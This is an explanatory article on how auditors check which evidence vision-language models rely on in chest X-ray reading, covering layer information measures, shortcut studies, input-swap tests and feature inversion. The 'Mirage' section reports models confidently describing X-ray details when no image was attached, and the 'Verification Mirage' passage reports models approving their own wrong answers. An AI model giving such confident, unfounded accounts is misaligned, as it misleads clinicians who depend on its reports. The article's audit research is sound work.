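# Reading a neural network's layers to check which evidence it relied on

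## What a layer holds, and what it means to rely on evidence

A neural network turns an input into an answer through a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces numbers that anyone with full access to the model can record. Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of trained models, have several methods for working out what those numbers represent. They can try to rebuild the input from the numbers, test them for specific information chosen beforehand, or have a second model describe them in sentences. These methods appeal to auditors, who have to check a model before others depend on it, because a model can give the right answer for a bad reason and its answers alone may never show this.

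Suppose a hospital gives a vision-language model, which accepts images and text together, a chest X-ray and a note from the same patient's file, and asks what the X-ray shows. The note is from a sports clinic and describes a twisted knee with an effusion, or fluid in the joint. The model correctly answers "pleural effusion", which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. It may have relied on the white area at the bottom of the lung, where a radiologist would look, or equally on the word "effusion" in the note. It may also have relied on a label marking the X-ray as taken at the bedside with a portable scanner, if bedside patients in the training data often had fluid on the lung. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) found that unrelated reports, including a knee X-ray report, turned some correct chest X-ray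 answers into wrong ones.

### One sequence for film and note

Most vision-language models have an image encoder, a lightweight adapter and a language decoder (*Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, 2025). Google's open model Gemma 3 4B is a convenient example. MedGemma 1.5 4B, a medical model that reads chest X-rays, has the same architecture as Gemma 3 4B and uses an image encoder called MedSigLIP, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026).

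*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions. The encoder receives the film at 896 by 896 pixels, cuts it into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a list of numbers for each patch. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 lists, and the adapter converts each one to the decoder's length of 2,560 numbers. The software splits the note and the question into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token also gets a list of 2,560 numbers. The decoder receives all these lists as one sequence. If the text takes up 100 tokens, the sequence has 356 positions, 256 of them for the film.

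The decoder then updates the whole sequence once in each of its 34 layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention updates each position by adding numbers computed from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces at one position for one input. In the example, each layer produces 356 activations, which contain about 900,000 numbers, and the full decoder produces about 31 million numbers. The model picks the first word of its answer from the last layer's activation at the last position.

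Each of the 256 image positions corresponds to a square of the film, but its activation can also hold information from elsewhere in the image because the encoder has already mixed information between patches. A position over the lung, for example, may carry traces of a label in the corner. Layouts differ between models. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes patches of 16 pixels and a cap on image positions that ranges from 70 to 1,120, and *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) counts the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 among models with no separate image encoder. These models still process one sequence through many layers.

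### Four questions about one layer

Suppose the auditor records layer 20 while the model processes the film and the note. To conclude that the answer rested on the fluid in the chest, the auditor has to settle four things:

1. Is the content in the layer?
2. Can the auditor read it there?
3. Does the later computation use it?
4. Is it relevant evidence, meaning a part of the input that bears on the question by the standards of radiology?

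Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the next. A layer can hold content in a form that the auditor's method can't detect. Even content that the auditor can easily read may have no effect on the answer. If it does affect the answer, it may still be something the model shouldn't rely on, such as the portable-scanner label.

### Present, but not readable

Encryption gives the plainest case of content that is present and unreadable. Suppose the clinic sends the knee note in encrypted form, and all an outsider wants to know is whether it concerns a knee or a chest, which are equally likely beforehand. Call the encrypted note $X$ and the body part $Y$. Claude Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, $H$, and the mutual information of $X$ and $Y$ is the amount by which $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$:

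$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Before the note arrives, the uncertainty is one bit. With RSA, a standard public-key cipher, the encrypted text and the public key together determine the original, so unlimited computation could recover it. Nothing about $Y$ then remains uncertain, and the encrypted note contains one full bit about the body part, exactly as much as the plain note. A clerk without the private key can still only toss a coin. (The example does need a cipher that unlimited computation could break. A one-time pad, whose key is random and as long as the message, leaves no information about the wording in the encrypted text alone.)

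Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, closed the gap between the measure and the clerk by writing the reader into the definition. Their reader has a limited set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules. Each rule $f$ takes either the message $x$ or a blank, $\varnothing$, and returns probabilities for the possible values of $Y$. The remaining uncertainty is the average penalty of the best rule in the set, and usable information is the drop in that penalty when the reader gets the message instead of the blank:

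$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The best rule for the clerk without the key is to give each answer a probability of one half, with or without the message, so the usable information is zero. A reader with the key gets the whole bit. A reader who has spotted some regularity in the encrypted text, and is right nine times in ten at 90% confidence, gets about 0.53 bits. If the set contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

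*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation which encodes something in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information about it but low usable information. How much can be decoded from a layer therefore depends on the method used to read it. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) met this problem in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* when measuring how much of a layer's input a second, small network could rebuild from the layer's output. In layers that reduce their input to fewer dimensions, larger rebuilding networks kept recovering more, so they treat their figures as lower bounds.

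The auditor's method and the rest of the model both take a layer's activations as input, and the rest of the model may be much better at extracting information from them. If the auditor looks for information about the chest fluid in layer 20 and finds nothing, layers 21 to 34 may still extract it. A failed reading is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, unless the auditor has also tried a much stronger method.

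### What a later layer can still contain

Shannon's measure has one property that makes it worth keeping. If each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output and from nothing else, then no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it did. This is the data-processing inequality. With $X$ now standing for the film and note together, and $A_k$ for all the activations of layer $k$:

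$$I(X; A_{k+1}) \le I(X; A_k)$$

If layer 12 had lost every trace of the fluid, layer 13 could not recover it, and the answer "pleural effusion" would have to come from something else. Anything about the film that an auditor finds in layer 20 must also have been in layer 19, in some form. Complete loss may be rare. Each layer in the example has about 655,000 numbers for a film of about 803,000 pixels, which leaves room for a great deal of detail, so merely finding some content in a layer is not very significant.

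Processing can increase usable information. Decrypting a note, for example, adds no information to it but lets the clerk read it. Xu and colleagues say this violates the inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says it does not, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The dispute is over wording, since both accept that usable information can rise and Shannon information cannot. An auditor using a simple method may well find the fluid more easily in layer 20 than in layer 5, although the layers in between add no new information about the film.

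The inequality applies only to a layer as a whole, with all its positions. A single position can gain information from one layer to the next, because attention brings it in from elsewhere in the sequence. The last position must gain information about the film this way for the film to affect the answer.

The other condition is that no connection bypasses the layer. Some models have such connections by design. In T5Gemma 2, described in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), every decoder layer receives the encoder's final output directly, as well as the output of the layer below. Information lost in one decoder layer can then reappear in the next, so an auditor of that model has to count the encoder's output as part of every layer. The residual connection found in nearly all such models, which adds a layer's input to its output, is not a problem if the auditor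 records the sum.

### Readable, but unused or irrelevant

A model relies on content in a layer if changing that content would change its answer, and successfully reading the content does not establish this. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested edited pictures, such as a three-legged ostrich. When a model still gave the familiar number, they could often recover the correct count from its middle layers. Similarly, layer 20 might contain a legible trace of the chest fluid even though the word "effusion" in the knee note produces the answer.

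A model's reliance on some content does not establish that the content is relevant. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, tested which image positions drive the answers of vision-language models and found that highly influential ones often lie outside the region in question. This suggests that the models rely on irrelevant content but doesn't prove it, because an encoder that mixes patches can store information about the lung at a position over the shoulder. Radiologists have to judge what counts as evidence, and no measurement inside the network can settle it. They would say that a football injury to the knee has no bearing on fluid in the chest, however strongly the two are associated in the training data.

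### Shortcuts, and why ordinary test scores miss them

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not evidence for it. Two studies of chest X-ray classifiers, both older than current vision-language models, show how such cues arise.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 films from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the films from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a network to identify the source of a film, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the films from these two places. Metal tokens that technicians put on the patient, visible in the corner of the film, made the source of some films easy to identify, but most regions of a film were enough by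 themselves. A pneumonia classifier trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films from them and 0.815 on films from Indiana. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH films by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

The pneumonia classifier may not have relied on the hospital, even though the hospital can be decoded from a film. Zech and colleagues got stronger evidence by drawing new training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was spread over the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal rates, the classifier scored 0.739 on new films from the same hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, the score rose to 0.899 on films from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 on films from Indiana.

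In the second case, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt the kind of classifier that several groups had reported as highly accurate. Those groups had taken their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and their COVID-19-negative X-rays from another, so every systematic difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. The rebuilt classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere. When the researchers swapped the left-right markers between positive and negative X-rays, the predictions moved towards the class in which each marker was more common, and they moved more than they did after swaps of random patches of the same size. Shifting the collarbones to the top edge of the image, which imitates a difference in how the patients stood or lay, also raised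 the predicted odds of COVID-19.

In both studies, ordinary testing had given a good score. Developers usually set aside part of their data before training and test on that part. The test films then come from the same hospitals and scanners as the training films, so a cue tied to the disease in training is still tied to it in the test. A classifier that uses the hospital therefore does no worse on the test than one that uses the lungs, and may well do better, as the unequal training sets of Zech and colleagues show. Accuracy measures how many answers are right, regardless of the evidence behind them. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) audited eight systems and found that a language model that never received the film outscored two models that did.

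Films from another hospital are a harder test, but they expose a shortcut only if the cue stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between COVID-19 and comparison films in much the same way in both of their collections, so a classifier could rely on positioning and still score well at the new hospital.

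## Swapping or removing an input to see whether the answer changes

An auditor who can run the model can expose a shortcut without films from another hospital by changing the scan or the note, asking the same question again and comparing the answers. This tests reliance directly, and it works on commercial models whose layers outsiders can't see. It can also rule out later explanations based on the layers. If no change to the scan ever changes the answer, information about the scan found in layer 20 can't explain the answer.

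Each way of changing the scan removes different information. Deleting the scan leaves the model with only the text. Replacing it with a plain grey picture still fills the image positions but removes the medical content. Cutting it into squares and shuffling them destroys the anatomy but keeps much of the local texture. Replacing it with another patient's scan gives the model an ordinary chest X-ray of the wrong person. The auditor can delete or swap the note in the same way.

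### Two scans and two notes

Suppose the question is whether the scan is abnormal. The auditor takes an abnormal scan and a normal one, a note with abnormal findings and a note with normal findings, and runs all four combinations. For each, they record the log-odds of "abnormal": the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "normal". Zero means the model is undecided. With invented figures, and the probability of "abnormal" in brackets:

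| | Abnormal note | Normal note |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 3.0 (95%) | −1.0 (27%) |
| Normal scan | 2.4 (92%) | −1.8 (14%) |

The effect of the scan is the difference between the rows, averaged over the two notes. The effect of the note is the difference between the columns, averaged over the two scans:

$$\text{scan} = \frac{(3.0-2.4)+(-1.0+1.8)}{2} = 0.7, \qquad \text{note} = \frac{(3.0+1.0)+(2.4+1.8)}{2} = 4.1$$

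The note has about six times the effect of the scan, and the final answer follows the note in all four cells. The scan's shift of 0.7 could still decide the answer when a vague note leaves the model close to zero, but an auditor who recorded only the answers would conclude that the scan has no effect. Ordinary test data would not reveal any of this. The scan and note usually agree there, so nearly every case falls in the top left or bottom right cell, where the model is correct.

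Whether an effect of 4.1 is a fault depends on what the note is about. A sensible reader would give some weight to yesterday's report on the same chest, but a radiologist would want a note about a knee to have no effect.

Running all four combinations can also reveal reliance that single swaps don't show. For example, a model might give 3.0 if either the scan or the note is abnormal, and −3.0 only if both are normal. If a patient's scan and note are both abnormal, swapping just one for a normal one leaves the answer at 3.0, so the model appears to rely on neither, but swapping both changes the answer to −3.0.

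### Reports that contradict the scan

Restrepo and colleagues ran swaps of this kind on eight models. They used 1,000 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports. Half were normal and half had exactly one of five conditions, most often pleural effusion, and the models had to say whether the scan was abnormal. The researchers then replaced either the text or the scan with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. The accuracies for two commercial models and two open ones were:

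| Model | Matching scan and text | Conflicting text | Conflicting scan | Text only | Scan only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

The two columns for conflicting inputs show nearly the same result twice, since the scan and text disagree in both. Restrepo and colleagues scored the conflicting-text answers against the scan's label and the conflicting-scan answers against the text's label, so a model that follows the text 82% of the time scores 0.18 with conflicting text and 0.82 with a conflicting scan. The result is still striking, but the small loss from a conflicting scan is not separate evidence.

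They also calculated a negative flip rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that the change turns into wrong ones:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\text{number right before and wrong after}}{\text{number right before}}$$

The rate is useful because accuracy can stay the same when a change makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. However, the rates reported for conflicting text seem inconsistent with the accuracies. GPT-5's rate is 0.619, but its accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.18, which means that at least 78% of its correct answers flipped. Restrepo and colleagues may have divided by all cases instead of only those the model first answered correctly, so the accuracies are safer to rely on.

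GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text alone and 67% from the scan alone, so following the text is sensible when it has to choose between them. Restrepo and colleagues also told the models to put the image first, but this made no meaningful difference. The instruction may have failed because the models defer to text, or because they read scans too poorly to do anything else.

The text-only scores may also be inflated. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, not from the scans. Restrepo and colleagues describe the text they gave the models as the report in one place and as the clinical history in another. If it included the report's findings, then a text-only score of 0.83 partly measures how well a model can repeat what the labelling software extracted. The clinical history alone would reveal much less about the labels. Neither possibility explains the fall to 0.18,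 because label errors could cause that only if most of the scans were labelled wrongly.

### Reports on other parts of the body

In a second experiment, Restrepo and colleagues used contradictory reports that were mostly about body parts other than the chest. They had GPT-5 write five earlier reports for each patient: a brain MRI, an abdominal CT, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and a previous chest X-ray. All five were normal if the current scan was abnormal, and abnormal if it was normal. Adding all five lowered LLaVA 1.5's score from 0.79 to 0.66 and MedGemma 1.5's from 0.85 to 0.71. GPT-5's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85.

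The two commercial models followed a wrong chest text most of the time but almost completely ignored the pile of other reports, so reliance on relevant text and reliance on irrelevant text are separate properties. The losses probably overstate the effect of irrelevant text, since a previous chest X-ray is relevant to a new one. For the patient with the twisted knee, the note is a bigger worry with a small open model than with GPT-5.

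*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, along with seven open models. A radiologist checked 240 cases, and for each one chose a plausible wrong diagnosis and approved text rewritten to suggest it. The models had to pick one of 12 labels, which is much harder than telling normal from abnormal. GPT-5.5 was right on 30.4% of cases from the scan alone and on 10.8% after reading a misleading preliminary note. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 21.2% to 11.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 28.3% to 10.4%. A misleading statement of why the doctor had ordered the X-ray lowered accuracy much less, to 27.9% for GPT-5.5.

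Lee and colleagues could separate persuasion from instability because their misleading inputs each suggested a particular wrong diagnosis. When misleading text turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the new answer matched the suggested diagnosis 74.6% of the time, averaged over the ten models. The match rate was 17.6% for misleading pictures, such as another patient's earlier film or an arrow pointing at the wrong place. These rates rest on few cases, since GPT-5.5 had only about 73 correct answers that could become wrong. The radiologist also overruled the original label in 26 of the 240 cases, so label errors in MIMIC-CXR are common, but not nearly common enough to account for GPT-5's 0.18. All the misleading material in *MC-CXR* concerns the chest, so it doesn't test whether the newer models would ignore a note about a knee.

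### Swaps that control the diagnosis

Swapping in a random patient's scan has two weaknesses. The new patient may have the same condition, in which case the answer should stay the same. And a model with erratic answers will change some of them after any swap. To address both, Lotfinia and colleagues ran two swaps for every question, one with another patient's film that had the same label for the finding and one with a film that had the opposite label. Counting only initially correct answers, they subtracted the percentage that changed under the same-label swap from the percentage that changed under the opposite-label swap. A perfect system would score 100. A system would score zero if it ignored the film or if its answers changed equally often under both swaps.

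Three of the five vision-language models in the audit, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, scored between 23 and 31. They changed about half of their correct answers when the new film had the opposite label and about a quarter when it had the same label. They clearly used the film, but they still gave the wrong answer for about half of the opposite-label films. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "Yes" to everything and scored zero. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label was opposite and 13.6% when it was the same, so its changes hardly depended on the finding. An auditor who ran only the opposite-label swap would have given it some credit for reading the film.

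An answer that changes with the label may still depend on something other than the disease. The replacement films matched on only one finding, and films of patients with fluid on the lung may also differ in tubes, other illnesses and how the technician took the picture. The portable-scanner label is one such difference. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the calculation on 680 questions where all three films had the same view, either front to back or back to front (most portable films are front to back). The scores of the systems that use the film dropped somewhat but remained between 16 and 34. The view is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but this check does not rule out the other differences.

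To locate the evidence on the film, the researchers blacked out the region a radiologist had marked. This changed 17.5% of Qwen3-VL's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma's and 33.5% of MedGemma's. A black rectangle of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirrored position, changed 10% to 15%. Radiologists also kept most of their correct answers when the marked region was black. On a set of 100 such films, one radiologist changed 38.4% of them and another changed 13.3%, while the three models changed 20.5% to 27.7%. Evidence often remains outside the box, so the share of correct answers that should change is well below 100%, but nobody knows exactly what it is. The radiologists were still much more accurate than the models. On a balanced set of 200 cases, they scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

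Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced the film with random noise or a photograph of a cat. The three models then said "No" every time they answered a question about whether a finding was present, though Gemma mostly declined to answer about the cat, saying "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". Accuracy after such a replacement is the share of questions to which "No" is correct. It depends on the model's default answer and the mix of cases, and is little evidence of how the model uses a real film.

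### Training with images and training without them

Further training on medical images may make a model rely less on them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared three versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks: the original (56.5% accuracy), one given extra training on text-only medical questions with a reward for correct answers (56.2%), and one given the same kind of training on questions with images (58.8%). When the researchers replaced each image with a random one from the same benchmark, the original changed 48.2% of its answers, and the version trained with images changed 39.8%.

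An answer that stays the same after the image is swapped may still depend on the image, because a random image will often have the same correct answer, particularly for yes-or-no questions. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore goes too far in concluding that the 60.2% of answers that did not change ignore the image. The paper's measures also give conflicting results. On one radiology benchmark, the image-trained version changed fewer answers than the original (29% against 43%) but lost more accuracy from the swap (17 points against 9). The paper suggests that better use of text could produce the larger loss, but a model that answered from the text alone would give the same answers before and after the swap and lose no accuracy. More likely, the image-trained version's changes were fewer but reduced accuracy more. With 100 questions per benchmark, small differences are weak evidence. On a pathology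 benchmark, the text-trained version scored 9 points higher with the wrong images, but the 95% interval ran from 21 points higher to 5 points lower.

A July 2026 follow-up, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), compared five conditions: the real image, a blank one, a shuffled one, no image, and a similar image with a different correct answer. The image-trained version scored 58.8% with the images and 54.8% without any. The original fell from 56.5% to 34.5%, although some of that drop may come from a difference in how it answers when there is no image. The researchers also trained a new version with an extra reward for changing its answer when a similar image replaced the real one. Its accuracy rose to 63.3%, but it still scored 50.8% with no image. The reward evidently did not make it more sensitive to shuffled images, since it kept the same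 answer for 70% of them, compared with 52% for the original.

The two papers are not independent evidence, because their blank-image and shuffled-image accuracies agree to the decimal place for the three models they share. But *Beyond Accuracy* describes shuffling as swapping in another picture, while the July paper describes it as scrambling patches of the same picture, so it is unclear which change produced the shuffled-image accuracies.

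The July paper also reports, from larger samples, that substituting a similar image lowered scores by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. The method of choosing substitutes may exaggerate this gap. Each substitute is a similar image whose own question has a different answer, but the answer to the original question may still be the same. Among the pairs used for training, the similarity score reached its maximum of 1.00, so some pairs may be the same picture attached to two questions.

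### Confident answers with no image at all

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked several commercial models 200 questions about pictures without attaching any, such as what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage. If an X-ray fails to upload in a hospital, the doctor may receive a confident description of it anyway.

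Four of the models also kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks after the researchers removed the images. Part of this is chance, because a model that scores 70% on yes-or-no questions would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random. For a stronger result, Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that cannot accept images on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. It beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions from the same benchmark, so the questions themselves must contain cues to the answers.

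GPT-5.1 did worse on most categories of question when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they removed the image without saying so. An auditor who announces the removal may therefore underestimate how well the model can do without the scan.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning benchmarks by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions from three benchmarks. On the microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter probably overcorrects, because it deletes questions that a model answers correctly from the text alone, even by luck, and keeps those it answers wrongly.

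*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that when the image is present, the output alone cannot reveal a mirage, an answer that doesn't rely on the image. Researchers therefore infer mirages by comparing the model's answers with and without the image. This comparison is imperfect because a model that can answer correctly without the image may still use it when given it, and the correct answer is the same whether the model read the image or guessed.

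Asking the model to check its own work is a poor substitute for these tests. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models judge their own answers to medical image questions, and the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. When the researchers replaced each image with its nearest match in the same dataset, the models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70.4% of the right ones. The verdicts depended on the image to about the same degree whether the answer was right or wrong.

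### What a changed answer leaves open

Grey squares, noise and black rectangles are unlike anything a hospital would send, so a model may react to the unfamiliar images instead of the missing evidence. Swapping in real films mostly avoids this problem, but the new film may conflict with the patient's age, history or earlier reports. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest editing films so that only the finding changes. This would make the comparison cleaner, provided that the editing software leaves no traces.

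Most of the published figures are also averages over many patients, so they may not describe the one a doctor is treating. A mean scan effect of 0.7 could come from an effect of 0.7 in every patient, or from zero in nine out of ten patients and 7.0 in the tenth. The auditor can run the two-by-two test on a single patient, but the result will depend on which other scan and note they swap in, so they would need to try several.

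In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether chest X-rays showed pneumothorax, or air around a collapsed lung. The model answered "No" for all 432 X-rays that showed it and all 432 that didn't, though it recognised 29% of enlarged hearts. Swapping an X-ray with pneumothorax for one without it therefore never changed the answer. On its own, this would suggest that the model couldn't detect the condition. But when Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, the classifier could detect pneumothorax from them.

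The same uncertainty applies to the film with fluid on the lung. If swapping it leaves the answer unchanged, the image encoder may have lost the information about the fluid before the decoder received anything. Or the decoder may have received that information but not used it, or used it but given far more weight to the word "effusion" in the note. All three cases produce the same answer and differ only in what happens in the layers.

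## Reconstructing the input from a layer's activations

The most direct way to see what a layer contains is feature inversion, which takes the activations recorded at, say, layer 20 and finds the film and note that produced them. The result is a picture or a text, which a radiologist can judge without knowing anything about neural networks. Feature inversion also seems well suited to the question that swapping films could not settle, which was whether information about the fluid on the lung disappeared in the image encoder or reached the decoder and had no effect there.

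A layer can turn many different inputs into the same activation, or nearly the same one. A reconstruction shows one of these inputs, and which one it shows depends on something other than the activation.

### A layer that keeps only a sum

Suppose a layer receives two numbers, the brightness at the base of the left and right lungs, and outputs only their sum. A healthy base has brightness 2 and a base with fluid has brightness 8. A patient with fluid on the right gives (2, 8), so the layer outputs 10. The pairs (8, 2), (5, 5) and (0, 10) also give 10, so we can't tell from the output which pair the layer received.

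Real models contain steps like this. Gemma 3 4B averages the encoder's lists over blocks of 16 neighbouring patches, and an average keeps exactly as much information as a sum. The encoder may arrange its numbers so that averaging loses little important information, but it's impossible to tell from the averages alone which patch contributed what.

One way to invert the toy layer is to start from a guess and change it in small steps until the sum is 10. Raising either number has the same effect on the sum, so the search raises both by the same amount. From (0, 0) it arrives at (5, 5), a moderate haze on both sides. From (6, 0) it arrives at (8, 2), which also matches the recorded output perfectly but puts fluid on the wrong side.

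A decoder trained on examples works differently. Suppose nine out of ten training films with a sum of 10 were (8, 2), with the fluid on the left, and the rest were (2, 8). A decoder that minimises average squared error returns the mean of these films, (7.4, 2.6), which no patient has. A generative decoder, which draws one realistic candidate at random, returns (8, 2) nine times out of ten. Either decoder will usually place this patient's fluid on the left because other patients had it there.

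A method's prior is the set of assumptions it uses to choose among candidate reconstructions. A detail that comes from the prior and was not in the activation is a confabulation.

### Searching for a matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, gave the search the form that later work builds on. Let $\Phi_0$ be the recorded activation and $\Phi(x)$ the activation that a candidate image $x$ produces. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to minimise

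$$\frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2} + \lambda_\alpha \sum_{i,j} |x_{i,j}|^{\alpha} + \lambda_V \sum_{i,j}\big[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\big]^{\beta/2}$$

The fraction measures the mismatch between the two activations. The term with $\alpha = 6$ grows steeply when a pixel leaves the normal range of brightness. The last term, with $\beta = 2$, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises images that are not smooth. In the toy example, this smoothness penalty would make the search end at (5, 5) wherever it started.

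Mahendran and Vedaldi applied the method to a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs. Reconstructions from the first few layers were almost exact copies of the input. The reconstruction from the last layer, which has only 1,000 numbers, showed several copies of a flamingo or its parts at different positions and sizes. Yet this layer had the smallest mismatch, at 8.5% of the typical distance between the activations of two images. A close match only means that the network responds to the reconstruction and the original in nearly the same way. When they weakened the penalties considerably, the match stayed very accurate but the results hardly looked like natural images, which shows that the natural appearance had come largely from the penalties.

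### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a second network, trained on pairs of activations and images. If the training minimises squared error, the ideal decoder returns the average of all the images that could have produced the activation, weighted by how common they are:

$$f(\Phi_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[x \mid \Phi(x) = \Phi_0\big]$$

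The average is sharp where the candidate images agree and blurred where they differ, so the blur gives some indication of which details the layer's activations don't determine. Once trained, the decoder takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for the search.

Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered the colours and rough positions of objects from the last layers of almost the same network. The search had lost both completely, so an auditor with only its results would have wrongly concluded that these layers discard colour.

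Dosovitskiy and Brox also showed that decoders can confabulate colour. They computed three older types of image description from greyscale photographs, then trained decoders to produce the colour originals. The descriptions contained no colour information, but the decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly. They left other areas grey and sometimes produced the wrong colour. Even the correct colours were confabulated, because they came from the training photographs. Comparing a reconstruction with the original therefore can't reveal a confabulation that happens to be correct.

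### Going back one stage at a time

Modern image encoders are transformers with many layers, and training a separate decoder for each depth requires many parameters. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) instead trained a small inverse network for each stage, which reconstructs only the activations of the previous stage. Running these networks in sequence reconstructs the image from a late stage's activations. If a model has $p$ parameters in $n$ equal stages, separate decoders that each go all the way back to the image need about $p(n+1)/2$ parameters in total, while the chain needs about $p$. For DETR, a model that draws boxes around objects, the chain reduced the total from 358 million parameters to 96 million.

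The chain's reconstructions also differ from those of a full decoder. When both worked from the last stage of the image classifier Swin, the chain's images had a larger squared pixel error (0.029 against 0.018), but classification accuracy on them was 46%, compared with 17% for the full decoder's. Rathjens and colleagues explain that the full decoder covers missing information with a grey average, while the chain has to fill the gap with something plausible at each stage. The chain's more recognisable pictures may be more dangerous for an auditor, because a grey area at least shows where information is missing.

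In images reconstructed from DETR's late stages, a man with a tie gained a suit, a row of bollards disappeared and a horse faced the other way. A stop sign that the researchers had coloured green was red in the reconstruction. The reconstructions clearly contained objects from the originals, but their average pixel error was larger than that of a plain image showing the dataset mean.

Rathjens and colleagues conclude that DETR turns objects into typical examples of their class. They could be right, but the inverse networks may also have added typical details, having learned from photographs in which ties go with suits and stop signs are red. A test without reconstruction provided better evidence. Recolouring whole images left DETR's performance unchanged but lowered the accuracy of ViT, a classifier whose reconstructions had kept the false colours. The comparison is rough because the two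 models perform different tasks, but it suggests that DETR's answers depend less on colour than ViT's.

### Drawing many images from one activation

Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, reconstructed images from a network's activations without using its weights. Their method only needs to query the network for its activations on a set of images. From an activation, one component predicts a typical image in compressed form, how uncertain each part is, and how neighbouring parts vary together. The method draws a random starting point from this prediction. Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator that the researchers adapted, then turns the starting point into a finished picture, using the activation at every step. Each draw gives a different picture for the same activation.

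Making reconstructions more realistic makes them less accurate. In the toy example, the averaging decoder has an expected squared error of 6.5, and the decoder that draws a realistic candidate has exactly twice that, 13.0. Perera and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off. Of the versions they compared, the one that always started from the predicted centre, with no random spread, had the best pixel accuracy and the worst realism scores.

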